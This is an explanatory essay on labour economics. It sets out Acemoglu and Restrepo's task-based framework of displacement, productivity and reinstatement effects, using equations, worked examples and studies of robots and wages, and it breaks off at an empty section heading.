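# Enhancement, Displacement and Reinstatement: Acemoglu and Restrepo's Framework for Technology and Work, Applied to Generative AI

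## Tasks, jobs and the three effects

To study whether labour-saving machines leave workers better or worse off, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, divide production into tasks and trace which ones people perform and which ones machines perform. In their account, a new technology can take tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It can also make production cheaper and so raise demand for the tasks people keep (the productivity effect), or create new tasks that suit people better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Much of their evidence comes from factory robots and office software, and economists now apply the same framework to generative AI.

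Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or program code, based on patterns in the very large number of examples its developers trained it on. Many current systems also work as agents, carrying out multi-step work and using other programs without a person directing each step.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

*Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2010) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's capacity to perform tasks. A worker can keep all her skills and still change tasks, because a machine has taken over some of her old ones or because others now pay better. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which involves design, fibre extraction, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing, transport and sales. Either labour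 (human work) or capital (machines and software) can perform each of these tasks.

To classify work, the ILO (2007), the United Nations' labour agency, defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. Bank teller is an occupation, one teller's post at a particular branch is a job, and counting out banknotes is a task.

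Technology usually takes over some tasks in a job and leaves the rest, so people with the same job title in different decades may do very different work. The Congressional Research Service takes this view in *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), and there is good evidence for it. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane combined official descriptions of American occupations with data on workers from 1960 to 1998. Their model of computers' effect on tasks could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, which a count of job titles would have missed. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly argues that the main effect of AI agents is to redistribute tasks among people, agents and robots, and that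 the disappearance of occupations is secondary.

### The wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, which is everything that employers pay for labour. Two quantities determine it. Value added is what a firm's sales bring in, less what the firm spends on materials and services from other firms; added up over the whole economy, it comes to GDP. The labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers, while the remainder goes to the owners of capital. Therefore

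Wage bill = value added × labour share.

This is true by definition, and it is useful because a technology can push the two terms on the right in opposite directions. Suppose a bakery sells bread for $500,000 a year and spends $200,000 on flour, power and packaging. Its value added is $300,000. If it pays its staff $180,000, the labour share is 60 percent. Now it buys a machine that shapes the loaves, and the labour share drops to 45 percent. If cheaper bread brings in so many customers that value added climbs to $450,000, the wage bill rises to $202,500. If value added reaches only $350,000, the wage bill falls to $157,500. The bakery has grown in both cases. (Staff as a group break even at $400,000.)

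The identity does not show how a change in the wage bill divides between the number of workers and their pay. If the wage bill shrinks by a tenth, there may be a tenth fewer workers on the same pay, or the same number of workers on a tenth less pay. The split depends on how readily people enter or leave work when pay changes and on frictions in the labour market, neither of which Acemoglu and Restrepo model in their 2019 paper.

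### What the older production function leaves out

Before the task approach, economists usually went straight from inputs to output with a production function of the form

Y = F(A_K K, A_L L).

Here Y is output, and K and L are the quantities of capital and labour. F is the rule that turns capital and labour into output, and A_K and A_L are multipliers for the productivity of each. Technology can enter only through these multipliers. When A_L doubles, every worker does the work of two at every task, so the shirt worker becomes twice as good at designing, weaving, dyeing and bookkeeping.

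Few real inventions have this form. A welding robot adds welding to the tasks that capital can do, without making human welders faster or improving the other machines in the plant. A chatbot that answers customers' questions about late parcels gives the firm another way to handle those questions, but it doesn't change how well a call-centre worker answers them. Even a chatbot that drafts replies for her to send makes her faster only at writing replies.

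The formula is unrealistic, and Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that it also leads to the wrong conclusions. An improvement in A_K or A_L does not change which tasks are done by people and which by machines, and for plausible values of the other quantities in the model it raises the demand for labour. An economist who starts from the formula has therefore more or less assumed that better technology will raise the demand for labour.

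The history of wages raises the same difficulty for the older model, which has two groups of workers (roughly, graduates and non-graduates) and technology that multiplies the productivity of one or the other. Acemoglu and Autor grant that this model tracks the rise in graduates' relative pay and, with small modifications, does so over the whole twentieth century. But in the model technical progress always raises everyone's wages, whereas the real earnings of low-skill American men fell over several decades. The model also cannot easily explain why jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew rapidly while those in the middle lost ground.

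Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, tested both kinds of explanation on the same data. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States, and followed each group's wages from 1980 to 2016. Tasks lost to automation and tasks gained through new work account for 67 to 84 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups. Their measures of the older kind of technical change, which multiplies the productivity of skilled workers, account for a few percentage points at most. These results come from researchers who developed the framework, and they cover only relative wages, so they leave out any gain that reaches all groups equally, as a rise in productivity might.

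### Where the framework came from

The idea that growth moves tasks from people to machines is older than the framework. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled innovations that need less labour and more capital. Producers adopt them only in countries with high productivity, where wages are high enough to justify the price of the machines, so they widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

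Autor and colleagues then concluded that computers could take over "routine" tasks, which a machine can perform by following explicit rules, such as doing a bookkeeper's sums or watching the temperature of a steel finishing line. They thought computers could not take over tasks that people perform without being able to state the rules, and quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell". Their examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, and they thought very few programs could form a persuasive argument. Generative AI has moved that boundary. The Congressional Research Service explains that it works from examples, whereas earlier software worked from instructions. It can therefore write prose or program code although nobody has written down the rules for doing either well. One can still use the 2003 method of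 going through a job task by task to find those a machine can perform, but the list of tasks computers cannot do is out of date.

Acemoglu and Autor developed the approach into a general model in which workers, machines and foreign suppliers compete for each task and the cheapest gets it. In their model, technology could replace workers in existing tasks or make them more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, added the creation of new tasks. They found that, for a given stock of capital and state of technology, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages, while new tasks do the opposite. Without new tasks, automation would confine people to an ever smaller set of old tasks and the labour share would decline steadily, which it did not do for most of modern history. The 2019 paper names the resulting effects and estimates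 them for the United States since the Second World War.

### The three effects

The displacement effect is the fall in labour demand when capital takes over tasks that people used to perform. For example, cash machines count out banknotes as bank tellers once did. Autor and colleagues remark that these machines cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation, but a machine can take over a task without copying everything a person did while performing it.

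In the productivity effect, a firm uses cheaper capital for one task, which makes its product cheaper or better, so it sells more and needs more of the work that machines do not do. As cash machines spread through American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, the number of branches and the total number of tellers grew, and tellers spent less time handing out cash and more time explaining financial services. The Congressional Research Service reports this as an association, which does not show that the machines caused the growth. Teller employment has since declined as banking has moved online. The effect is stronger when the machine saves more money, so a machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces displaces them with little gain in demand for other work.

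The reinstatement effect is the increase in labour demand when new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning that people do better at them, relative to machines, than at other work. For example, online banking needs people to write the app and keep it secure, and no bank employed anyone to do either in 1960. Acemoglu and Restrepo count app development and computer security among the new tasks that computers created, and they cite machinists, conductors and repairmen as nineteenth-century examples.

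The effects come in pairs, which the 2019 paper writes as two sums:

Effect of automation on labour demand = productivity effect + displacement effect

Effect of new tasks on labour demand = productivity effect + reinstatement effect

Both terms of the second sum are positive, so new tasks always raise the demand for labour. The terms of the first sum have opposite signs, so automation can raise or lower that demand. But these are totals over all workers, and the teller who loses her job is seldom the person who writes the app. The Congressional Research Service notes that new jobs may arise in other industries or towns, and research links job loss to lasting reductions in income and even worse health.

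### Two meanings of "enhancement"

People who discuss AI at work often contrast displacement with "enhancement". They may mean what Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect, or they may mean augmentation, which is making workers better or faster at tasks they continue to perform. Augmentation acts directly on workers, while the productivity effect is the increase in labour demand that follows from any technology that lowers costs, whether it assists workers or replaces them. The productivity effect can therefore benefit people who never use the technology, such as a teller hired because the bank could now afford another branch.

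The productivity effect, taken by itself, always raises demand for labour. Augmentation also has a productivity effect, but its total result can be bad for the workers concerned. Suppose a better drill lets a worker make twice as many holes in an hour, but builders want hardly any more holes, however cheap they become. About half the drilling hours are then no longer needed, and drillers' pay may fall. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can happen when demand for the task responds weakly to its price, so they object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting". AI may therefore make someone better at her work without raising her pay.

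Other authors define the effects differently. Wiles and Horton (2024) use "augmentation effect" for the creation of new tasks and jobs, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, and they list higher productivity among workers who use AI as a separate effect. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) includes the creation of new tasks in the productivity effect. This obscures a distinction, because new tasks raise the labour share while the productivity effect alone leaves it unchanged. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* calls the third effect "job creation", which is slightly misleading because new tasks often appear within existing jobs.

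Hamblin (2022), in *Technology in care systems*, restates the three effects for adult social care in the United Kingdom, but describes the productivity effect in two ways. She first describes it much as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, as growing demand for tasks that machines do not perform, such as personal care. In her research question, she instead treats it as technology carrying out the routine and mundane parts of carers' work. Under the 2019 definitions, a machine that takes over a carer's routine task displaces labour from that task, and a productivity effect would appear as more demand for the care that remains. Hamblin's second version is closer to augmentation at the level of the whole job, where the machine does the routine work and the carer has more time for people.

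Her evidence gives little support to that hope. In studies of robots in Japanese, Danish and Finnish care homes, staff had to supervise the machines and excuse their mistakes, and in one home they copied a robot's movements in an exercise class they used to lead and had enjoyed leading. The case for reinstatement is much clearer. Hamblin draws on visits over six to nine months to 60 older people in England, many of whom had telecare, the alarm pendants and home sensors that alert a call centre when something goes wrong. Telecare depends on people to assess clients, install the devices, answer the alarms (England alone has 158 centres for this) and go out to those who have fallen. Studies of this kind cannot establish whether total demand for care workers rose or fell, but they do show the quality of the new work, which the wage bill does not measure. Jobs in the alarm centres are often insecure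 and badly paid, and staff put up with verbal abuse as well as comforting frightened or confused callers.

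## Displacement: how automation takes tasks from workers

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange all the tasks needed to make a product along a line, with machines doing those at one end and people doing the rest. Automation moves the boundary so that machines do some of the tasks people did before.

### A line of tasks

Each task has a position on the line, z, between N − 1 and N. If N is 1, the line runs from 0 to 1. For the bakery whose labour share fell from 60 to 45 percent when it bought a loaf-shaping machine, mixing dough might be near 0, shaping loaves around 0.5, and serving customers and inventing recipes closer to 1. The order matters because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are better at tasks with a higher z, both in absolute terms and compared with machines.

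In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those at or below a threshold, I. Automation is a rise in I. In the bakery, the new machine raised I from 0.40 to 0.55, so every task between those two points passed from staff to capital.

A rise in N stands for the arrival of new tasks at the top of the line, where people have the greatest advantage. Since the line always has a length of one, the oldest task at the bottom then drops out. (In another version new tasks add to the old ones, and little changes.)

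The output of a single task depends on who can do it:

Output of task z = A_L γ_L(z) l(z) + A_K γ_K(z) k(z), if z is at or below I

Output of task z = A_L γ_L(z) l(z), if z is above I

Here l(z) and k(z) are the amounts of labour and capital used in task z. A_L and A_K are the multipliers from the older production function, which apply equally to every task, while γ_L(z) and γ_K(z) measure how productive workers and machines are at task z. Labour's comparative advantage in higher tasks means the ratio γ_L(z)/γ_K(z) rises with z.

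### From tasks to output

A loaf needs mixing, shaping and selling, so total output combines the output of all the tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks are complements and the firm cannot do without any of them for long. Above 1, it shifts readily towards whichever tasks have become cheaper. Adding up along the line gives

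Y = Π(I, N) × [Γ(I, N)^(1/σ) (A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ(I, N))^(1/σ) (A_K K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Output is a mixture of all the labour and all the capital, with weights that depend on Γ and 1 − Γ. The term Π in front measures productivity, and it rises when a task goes to whichever of the two does it more cheaply. σ now also measures how easily capital substitutes for labour in production as a whole. Economists had used functions of this shape for decades with fixed weights, but here the weights depend on I and N, so an invention can change them.

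Γ is the task content of production, the share of tasks that labour performs, adjusted for how productive labour and capital are at their tasks:

Γ(I, N) = ∫_I^N γ_L(z)^(σ−1) dz ÷ [∫_{N−1}^I γ_K(z)^(σ−1) dz + ∫_I^N γ_L(z)^(σ−1) dz].

The top of the fraction adds up the tasks that people perform, from I to N, each with a weight that depends on how good people are at it. The bottom is the same sum plus the machines' tasks, from N − 1 to I. When σ = 1, each weight is a number raised to the power zero, which is 1. The top is then the length of labour's stretch of the line, N − I, and the bottom is the length of the whole line, which is 1. So Γ = N − I, and the bakery's Γ fell from 0.60 to 0.45. For other values of σ, Γ is not a simple length, but a rise in I still lowers it because it moves tasks from labour's sum to capital's.

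### Why the labour share falls

The labour share follows from the output function:

s_L = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((R/A_K) ÷ (W/A_L))^(1−σ)].

W is the wage and R is the rental price of capital, which is the cost of using a machine for a given time. Dividing each by its multiplier gives an effective price. If A_L doubles while the wage stays the same, the effective price of labour halves.

The fraction (1 − Γ)/Γ compares the tasks done by machines with those done by people. The rest of the formula is a price term, and its effect depends on σ. When effective wages rise and σ is below 1, the firm still needs the tasks that people perform and pays more for them, so labour's share grows. If σ is above 1, the firm cuts back on those tasks so much that labour's share shrinks. At σ = 1 the price term equals 1, so the labour share equals Γ. In the older production function, only prices could change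 the labour share.

The table applies the formula to the bakery, on the supposition that effective labour costs twice as much as effective capital.

| σ | Labour share when Γ = 0.60 | Labour share when Γ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 54% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 43% | 29% |

σ makes a large difference to the level, but the share falls in every row. The price term is a positive number whatever σ may be, and automation increases the fraction that multiplies it.

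One might object that automation also changes wages and the price of machines, so that the price term could move the other way and undo the fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also write the labour share in terms of quantities:

s_L = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ)^(1/σ) × (A_K K ÷ A_L L)^((σ−1)/σ)].

If the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, automation changes only Γ on the right-hand side, and the labour share falls again.

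With K and L fixed in this way, they derive the effect of a small rise in I on the demand for labour, where "log" means that the changes are proportional ones:

Change in log labour demand = change in log output + (1/σ) × ((1 − s_L)/(1 − Γ)) × change in log Γ.

The change in output is the productivity effect. The remaining term is the displacement effect, which is always negative because Γ falls. At σ = 1 it equals the proportional fall in Γ, which is a quarter for the bakery. If value added had stayed at $300,000, the wage bill would have fallen from $180,000 to $135,000. Whether extra sales make up the difference depends on the productivity effect.

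The same formula implies that each newly automated task reduces labour demand by a larger percentage as automation advances. Suppose a product requires a hundred equally important tasks and σ is again 1. Before any gain in output, automating one task cuts labour demand by about 1.7 percent if people perform sixty of them, and by 5 percent if they perform only twenty.

### What the model assumes

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that firms use capital in every task where it can do the work. For this to be the cheapest choice, the ratio of wages to the price of capital has to lie between two limits:

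(A_L/A_K) × γ_L(I)/γ_K(I) < W/R < (A_L/A_K) × γ_L(N)/γ_K(N − 1).

The left-hand inequality means a machine is cheaper than a person at the threshold task. People's advantage is smaller still at lower tasks, so the machine is cheaper there too. The right-hand inequality means a person doing the newest task costs less than a machine doing the oldest one, so firms take up new tasks at once. If wages are low or machines are expensive, the left-hand inequality fails and people keep doing work that a machine could do, as in the poorer countries of Zeira's model. A further advance in technology then changes nothing until prices change. The threshold I therefore marks the tasks firms actually automate, as well as those they could automate, only when the left-hand inequality holds.

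The labour share formula also holds only if firms hire until the last worker adds as much to output as she costs. The argument relies on competitive markets for this condition, which is weaker than perfect competition. Wages may differ between industries, for example, and the formula still holds. But if a few firms come to dominate a market and raise their prices, profits grow and the labour share shrinks even though machines have taken over no tasks. An economist who looked only at the labour share would mistake this fall for automation.

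Within a single task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes, because the equation for a task adds their contributions together. If an hour of machine time replaces three hours of a person's time, it does so however much of either the firm uses, and the whole task goes to whichever is cheaper. The model fits work that a person and a machine do together badly. When a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, for example, the model has to treat marking and judging as separate tasks. Substitution within a task is also separate from σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. A machine can replace people completely at shaping loaves even if shaping loaves is no substitute for mixing dough.

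### Robots in American local labour markets

Industrial robots come close to a pure rise in I, because they weld, paint, assemble and pack without a human operator. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) used them to measure how automation affected employment and pay in the United States. They counted only machines that work automatically, can be reprogrammed and have more than one purpose, which excludes looms, cranes and lifts. The number of these robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, an increase of about one robot per thousand workers.

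The researchers had no local robot counts, so they inferred each area's exposure from its industries. They used robot counts for 19 industries and divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones (areas within which people live and work). For example, if an industry employs a tenth of a zone's workers and nationally adds ten robots per thousand workers beyond what its growth in output would bring, it contributes one robot per thousand workers to that zone's exposure. Exposure was well under one robot per thousand workers in much of the country, but between five and ten in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas.

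Simply comparing exposed and unexposed zones could mislead. For example, American car makers might have bought robots because their unions had won higher wages, and the higher wages, not the robots, might have eliminated the jobs. The researchers therefore predicted American exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. They combined this with each zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots mattered. The resulting estimates should reflect advances in robotics rather than problems specific to American firms.

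One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in private employment by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone without new robots. Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages had followed the same path in the more exposed zones as elsewhere, which is evidence that these places were not already declining. The result holds after controlling for Chinese imports and the decline of routine work, and it does not depend on the car industry, where robots are most common.

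The national loss is smaller, because the rest of the country benefits from cheaper goods and some of the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42 percent of wages, or about 3.3 jobs per robot and 400,000 jobs in total. These figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between zones and on assumptions such as that a robot does the work of three people in its tasks and cuts costs there by 30 percent. Their 2017 working paper gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages, so older accounts of the study contain different numbers.

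The study also found that, across the 19 industries, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in the labour share between 1992 and 2007. Value added grew faster in the industries that adopted more robots, while their employment fell. The model predicts this pattern, but with so few industries the evidence is only a correlation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such losses from other kinds of investment, including computers, and they take this as support for separating automation from capital in general. The finding about computers is harder to interpret, because a single figure for IT spending combines software that takes over office tasks with software that helps people do them.

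*Robots at Work* (2018), an earlier study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, compared industries in several countries. It also found higher productivity and fewer jobs for low-skilled workers, but wages rose. The American study instead measures what happens to a whole local economy, including people who never worked near a robot, which may explain part of the disagreement. It is strong evidence that displacement can outweigh the productivity effect in the places where it happens, but it covers one technology, in factories, and most of its results stop in 2007.

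### Which workers lose tasks

A model with tasks on a single line and one kind of labour cannot show which workers bear the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *A task-based approach to inequality*, therefore drop the line and let skilled workers, unskilled workers and capital compete for each task, which goes to whoever does it most cheaply. Automation is then an improvement in machines at any set of tasks that people have been doing. A group's loss depends on how much of its own work falls in that set. If robots take over welding, unskilled workers lose a good part of what they did best and skilled workers lose almost nothing, so the gap between their wages widens. This can happen even if the robots barely raise productivity.

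In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo measure task displacement for 500 groups of American workers, similar to the groups in *Tasks at work*. Displacement is high for groups that specialised in routine tasks in industries where automation reduced the labour share, such as men without a college degree in car plants. It accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016. The measure keeps its explanatory power when they control for the decline of unions and the growth of market power.

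This is a large share for one cause, but the measure is indirect because it does not track individual workers' tasks over time. It relies on the assumptions that only routine tasks were open to automation and that, within an industry, machines took over every group's routine tasks at the same rate. Those are reasonable approximations for the decades of robots and office software, but they would be poor ones for generative AI, which drafts letters and writes code. Like the estimate in *Tasks at work*, this one covers only relative wages.

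### Losing a task and losing a job

In the model nobody becomes unemployed. The number of workers is fixed, and when machines take over some tasks, everyone works on the tasks that remain. Each remaining task then has more labour, and the wage falls unless output grows enough to prevent it. "Displacement" means that labour as a whole has left a task, which doesn't imply that any particular person has left an employer.

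The same loss of tasks can affect workers differently, depending largely on how the employer responds. Suppose ten clerks in an insurance office each spend 30 percent of their time copying details from forms, and software takes over the copying, which had taken up the equivalent of three clerks' time. The firm might keep all ten and have them handle more claims, cut everyone's hours, or dismiss three. It might instead leave the next three vacancies unfilled, in which case the people who lose out are those who would have applied for the jobs.

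When automation displaces workers, other people in the area may lose their jobs too, even if machines cannot do their tasks. In the robots study, manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 points of a 0.45 percentage point fall in local employment. Most of the rest came from construction, shops and personal services, which used almost no robots but lost business because their customers had less to spend.

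Displaced workers also move to other tasks less easily than the model assumes. As machinists, welders and assemblers lost work in the exposed zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupations with clear gains. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for one. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the loss of employment was about 40 percent smaller and the loss of wages about 40 percent larger. They suggest that falling wages may have brought back some of the jobs.

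## The productivity effect: when automation raises demand for labour

When automation lowers a firm's prices, the jobs this creates may be in other firms or even other industries. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, point out that customers can buy what they bought before and spend the money left over on many other things. The firms that sell those things then hire people, often in ordinary occupations. Caselli and Manning grant that this chain may not always hold. Whether the hiring makes up for the lost tasks depends largely on how much money the machine saves.

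### How a cheaper task raises output

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the productivity effect takes a simple form when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals 1 and the amounts of capital and labour stay the same:

Change in log output = share of tasks automated × log cost gap

Log cost gap = log of [(W ÷ A_L γ_L(I)) ÷ (R ÷ A_K γ_K(I))]

The top of the fraction is the cost of having a person produce one unit of the task at the threshold I, and the bottom is the cost of having a machine produce it. If the two costs are equal, the gap is zero and automation adds nothing to output.

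Suppose a task takes up 5 percent of a firm's spending and a machine cuts its cost by 27 percent. The firm saves about 1.4 percent of its total costs. The formula gives slightly more, 1.6 percent, because the firm also uses more of the task now that it is cheaper.

When σ = 1, each task receives a fixed share of total spending. A 1.6 percent rise in output therefore raises spending on every task that people keep by 1.6 percent.

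### High wages and so-so technologies

The wage is the numerator of the fraction, so the same machine yields a larger gain where it replaces better-paid workers. Suppose a machine does an hour's worth of work for $14.60. It saves 27 percent against a worker who costs $20 an hour and nearly two-thirds against one who costs $40. Automating 5 percent of tasks causes the same displacement in both cases, but it raises output by 1.6 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second.

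A firm will replace its staff with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that takes over tasks but lowers costs very little. In their 2019 paper, they mention automated customer service, which replaced human agents without doing the job especially well. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the field, adds that the saving also depends on whether the skills that the machine replaces are scarce. A machine that saves little is therefore a greater threat to total labour demand than one that takes over the same tasks and saves a lot.

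High wages strengthen the effect only if they reflect what the worker could produce elsewhere. Some jobs pay more than that, for example because a union has bargained well, and economists call the excess a rent. Suppose the $20 worker could earn only $13 in her next best job. The firm gains $5.40 an hour by using the machine, but she loses $7, so together they are $1.60 an hour worse off.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study such losses in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Firms have a special incentive to automate tasks that carry rents, because labour looks most expensive to them there. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the resulting waste cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States since 1980. That range is wide and rests partly on a model of how wages adjust throughout the economy. Even at 60 percent, the economy would have gained much less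 from automation than firms saved.

### A worked example with capital fixed

Suppose people perform 60 percent of tasks and σ is 1. If machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks, the labour share falls from 60 to 55 percent. Output then has to rise by about 9 percent (60/55 ≈ 1.09) to keep the wage bill unchanged.

If the machines do these tasks for 27 percent less than people did, the log cost gap is 0.315. Output rises by 0.05 × 0.315, or about 1.6 percent, and the wage bill becomes

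1.016 × 55 ÷ 60 = 0.931

times its former size, a fall of about 7 percent. Since the number of workers is fixed, the average wage falls by 7 percent too. The owners of capital do well. Their share of income rises from 40 to 45 percent while their stock of machines stays the same, so the rental price of a machine goes up by about 14 percent. (As machines become dearer and people cheaper, the saving shrinks, so 27 percent should be read as the average over the five points.)

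To find the break-even point, consider a very small further step in automation. Output rises by the size of the step times the log cost gap. Labour's share of income falls by the size of the step, which as a proportion of that share is the step divided by the labour share. The wage bill rises only if the gain is larger than the loss:

log cost gap > 1 ÷ labour share.

With a labour share of 60 percent, the gap must exceed 1.67, which means the machine must cost less than about 19 percent as much as the worker. If the worker costs $20 an hour, the machine must cost less than $3.80. The condition becomes harder to meet as the labour share falls. The machine must cost less than 11 percent as much as the worker when the labour share is 45 percent, and less than 1 percent as much when it is 20 percent.

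If the stock of capital were fixed and the labour share were 60 percent, automation would have to cut the cost of a task by 80 percent or more to raise demand for labour. Few technologies save that much when firms first adopt them, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed a saving of only 30 percent for robots. With fixed capital, almost all automation would therefore lower the demand for labour.

### When capital can grow

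When the rental price of machines has risen by 14 percent, investors soon build more of them, until the return is back to normal. The new machines make people in the remaining tasks more productive, because bakers who can shape more loaves need more dough and more people at the counter.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, use an accounting rule that shows who receives the gain from a technology. When capital has 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, it reads

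productivity gain = 0.60 × wage growth + 0.40 × growth in the rental price of capital.

The productivity gain is the extra output from the same amounts of capital and labour, which is 1.6 percent in the example. If the rental price returns to its old level, the second term is zero and all of the gain goes to wages. The average wage then rises by 1.6 ÷ 0.60, or about 2.6 percent. The table shows both stages of the example.

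| | Before | Capital fixed | Capital grows until the rental price is back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Output | 100 | 101.6 | 112 |
| Stock of capital | 100 | 100 | 126 |
| Rental price of capital | 100 | 114 | 100 |
| Wage bill | 60 | 55.9 | 61.6 |

The labour share is as low in the last column as in the middle one. Wages rise in the long run because output grows by 12 percent, more than the 9 percent needed to make up for the lost tasks. Most of that growth comes from the extra capital, and people have to save enough to pay for it.

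### Caselli and Manning's argument

Caselli and Manning show that the long-run result does not depend on the details of the task model. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive and that the interest rate is constant. In the simplest version there is one good, which people can either consume or use as capital, and one kind of worker. Whatever is left after paying for capital goes to workers:

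wL = F(L, K, θ) − (r + δ)K.

F is total output, θ is the state of technology, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. When θ improves, output rises directly, and it rises again because firms invest in more capital. But firms invest only until another machine adds exactly as much to output as it costs, so the output from the extra capital only covers its cost and leaves the wage bill unchanged. The direct gain all goes to labour. The proof does not depend on whether the technology helps workers or replaces them.

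Workers receive the gain because labour is the only input in fixed supply. Firms can buy more machines at the same price, so competition between them passes the gain on to workers. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out that Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist, reached the same conclusion in 1965. Simon started from the example of horses, whose numbers fell when engines reduced demand for them, which does not necessarily happen with human workers.

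Caselli and Manning add a further condition for an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. The average real wage rises if investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They cite evidence that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. They also show that average wages can fall if a new technology makes machines far more useful to producers of consumer goods but nobody gets better at building machines, because machines then become relatively more expensive.

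Other assumptions matter too. If production came to depend on a scarce input besides labour, such as a rare mineral needed for robots, the owners of that input could take the gain. Wages could fall if new technology weakened competition and let firms raise their mark-ups. If people could build robots identical to themselves, labour would no longer be in fixed supply, and wages and the prices of all goods would fall to zero. Caselli and Manning think their model is a poor guide to that case because it compares steady states and leaves out the transition between them.

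### Why the average wage may still fall

The assumption of a constant interest rate has attracted the most direct reply. Caselli and Manning noted that a rising interest rate could reduce wages, but saw no clear reason why technology would raise it. Moll and colleagues give one. In their model, fortunes do not last, because owners lose money or have heirs who spend it. New savers, who start with only their wages, must therefore keep rebuilding the stock of capital. When automation makes capital more important relative to labour, they have to save faster, which they do only if the return is permanently higher. Part of the productivity gain then goes to the owners of wealth.

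In the worked example, a permanent increase of only about 4 percent in the rental price of capital would offset the whole gain and leave the average wage where it started.

Moll and colleagues simulated automation in the United States from 1980 to 2014, with a saving of 30 percent on each automated task and a total productivity gain of 2.5 percent. If the return to wealth had stayed constant in the long run, the average wage would have risen by about 4 percent. In their model, the return instead rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, and the average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 and 1 percent lower in the long run, even though they assume that savers respond quite strongly to higher returns.

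The evidence on returns is mixed. Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980, which seems to contradict the model. Moll and colleagues argue that the relevant figure is the return investors earn on all their wealth, which they estimate rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Rising market power could also have raised profits over the same years, so the increase does not show that automation caused it. But their argument shows that the long-run rise in average wages depends on how readily people save, which has little to do with the technology.

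### Groups that lose while the average rises

Even when the average wage rises, some workers can be permanently worse off. Suppose the workers in the example form two groups, each performing 30 percent of tasks, and all the newly automated tasks come from one group. If its members cannot move into the other group's work, their share of income falls from 30 to 25 percent. Output is 12 percent higher in the long run, so their wages fall by about 7 percent, while the other group's rise by 12 percent and the average rises by 2.6 percent.

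Restrepo shows that when capital is easy to expand, a group's real wage falls in this way only if the displaced workers find it hard to move to other tasks and the saving from automation is small. If they could move easily, all wages would rise together. If the saving were large enough, higher demand would outweigh their lost tasks even if they couldn't move. In the example, that would require machines to do the work for about a third of what the displaced workers cost, rather than the assumed 73 percent.

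Caselli and Manning accept most of this, writing that some groups, or even a majority of workers, may lose, and that some kinds of labour could lose all their value. But they claim that at least one group must gain. In the abstract of the published version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), they more cautiously call a fall in all wages "unlikely". They also prove that every worker gains if people can choose their occupations freely, since a group whose pay fell behind would shrink until its pay caught up. They think free choice of occupation is a reasonable approximation for the long run, because the numbers of people in different occupations have changed enormously while relative pay has changed much less.

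That argument applies better to people who have yet to choose a career than to a 50-year-old machinist. The wage gaps that Acemoglu and Restrepo trace to automation opened over 36 years, which suggests that workers move slowly between kinds of work. Caselli and Manning's other remedy is to tax the winners and compensate the losers. The gain in the example would be large enough to pay for that, though Caselli and Manning admit the politics would be difficult.

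### Deepening of automation

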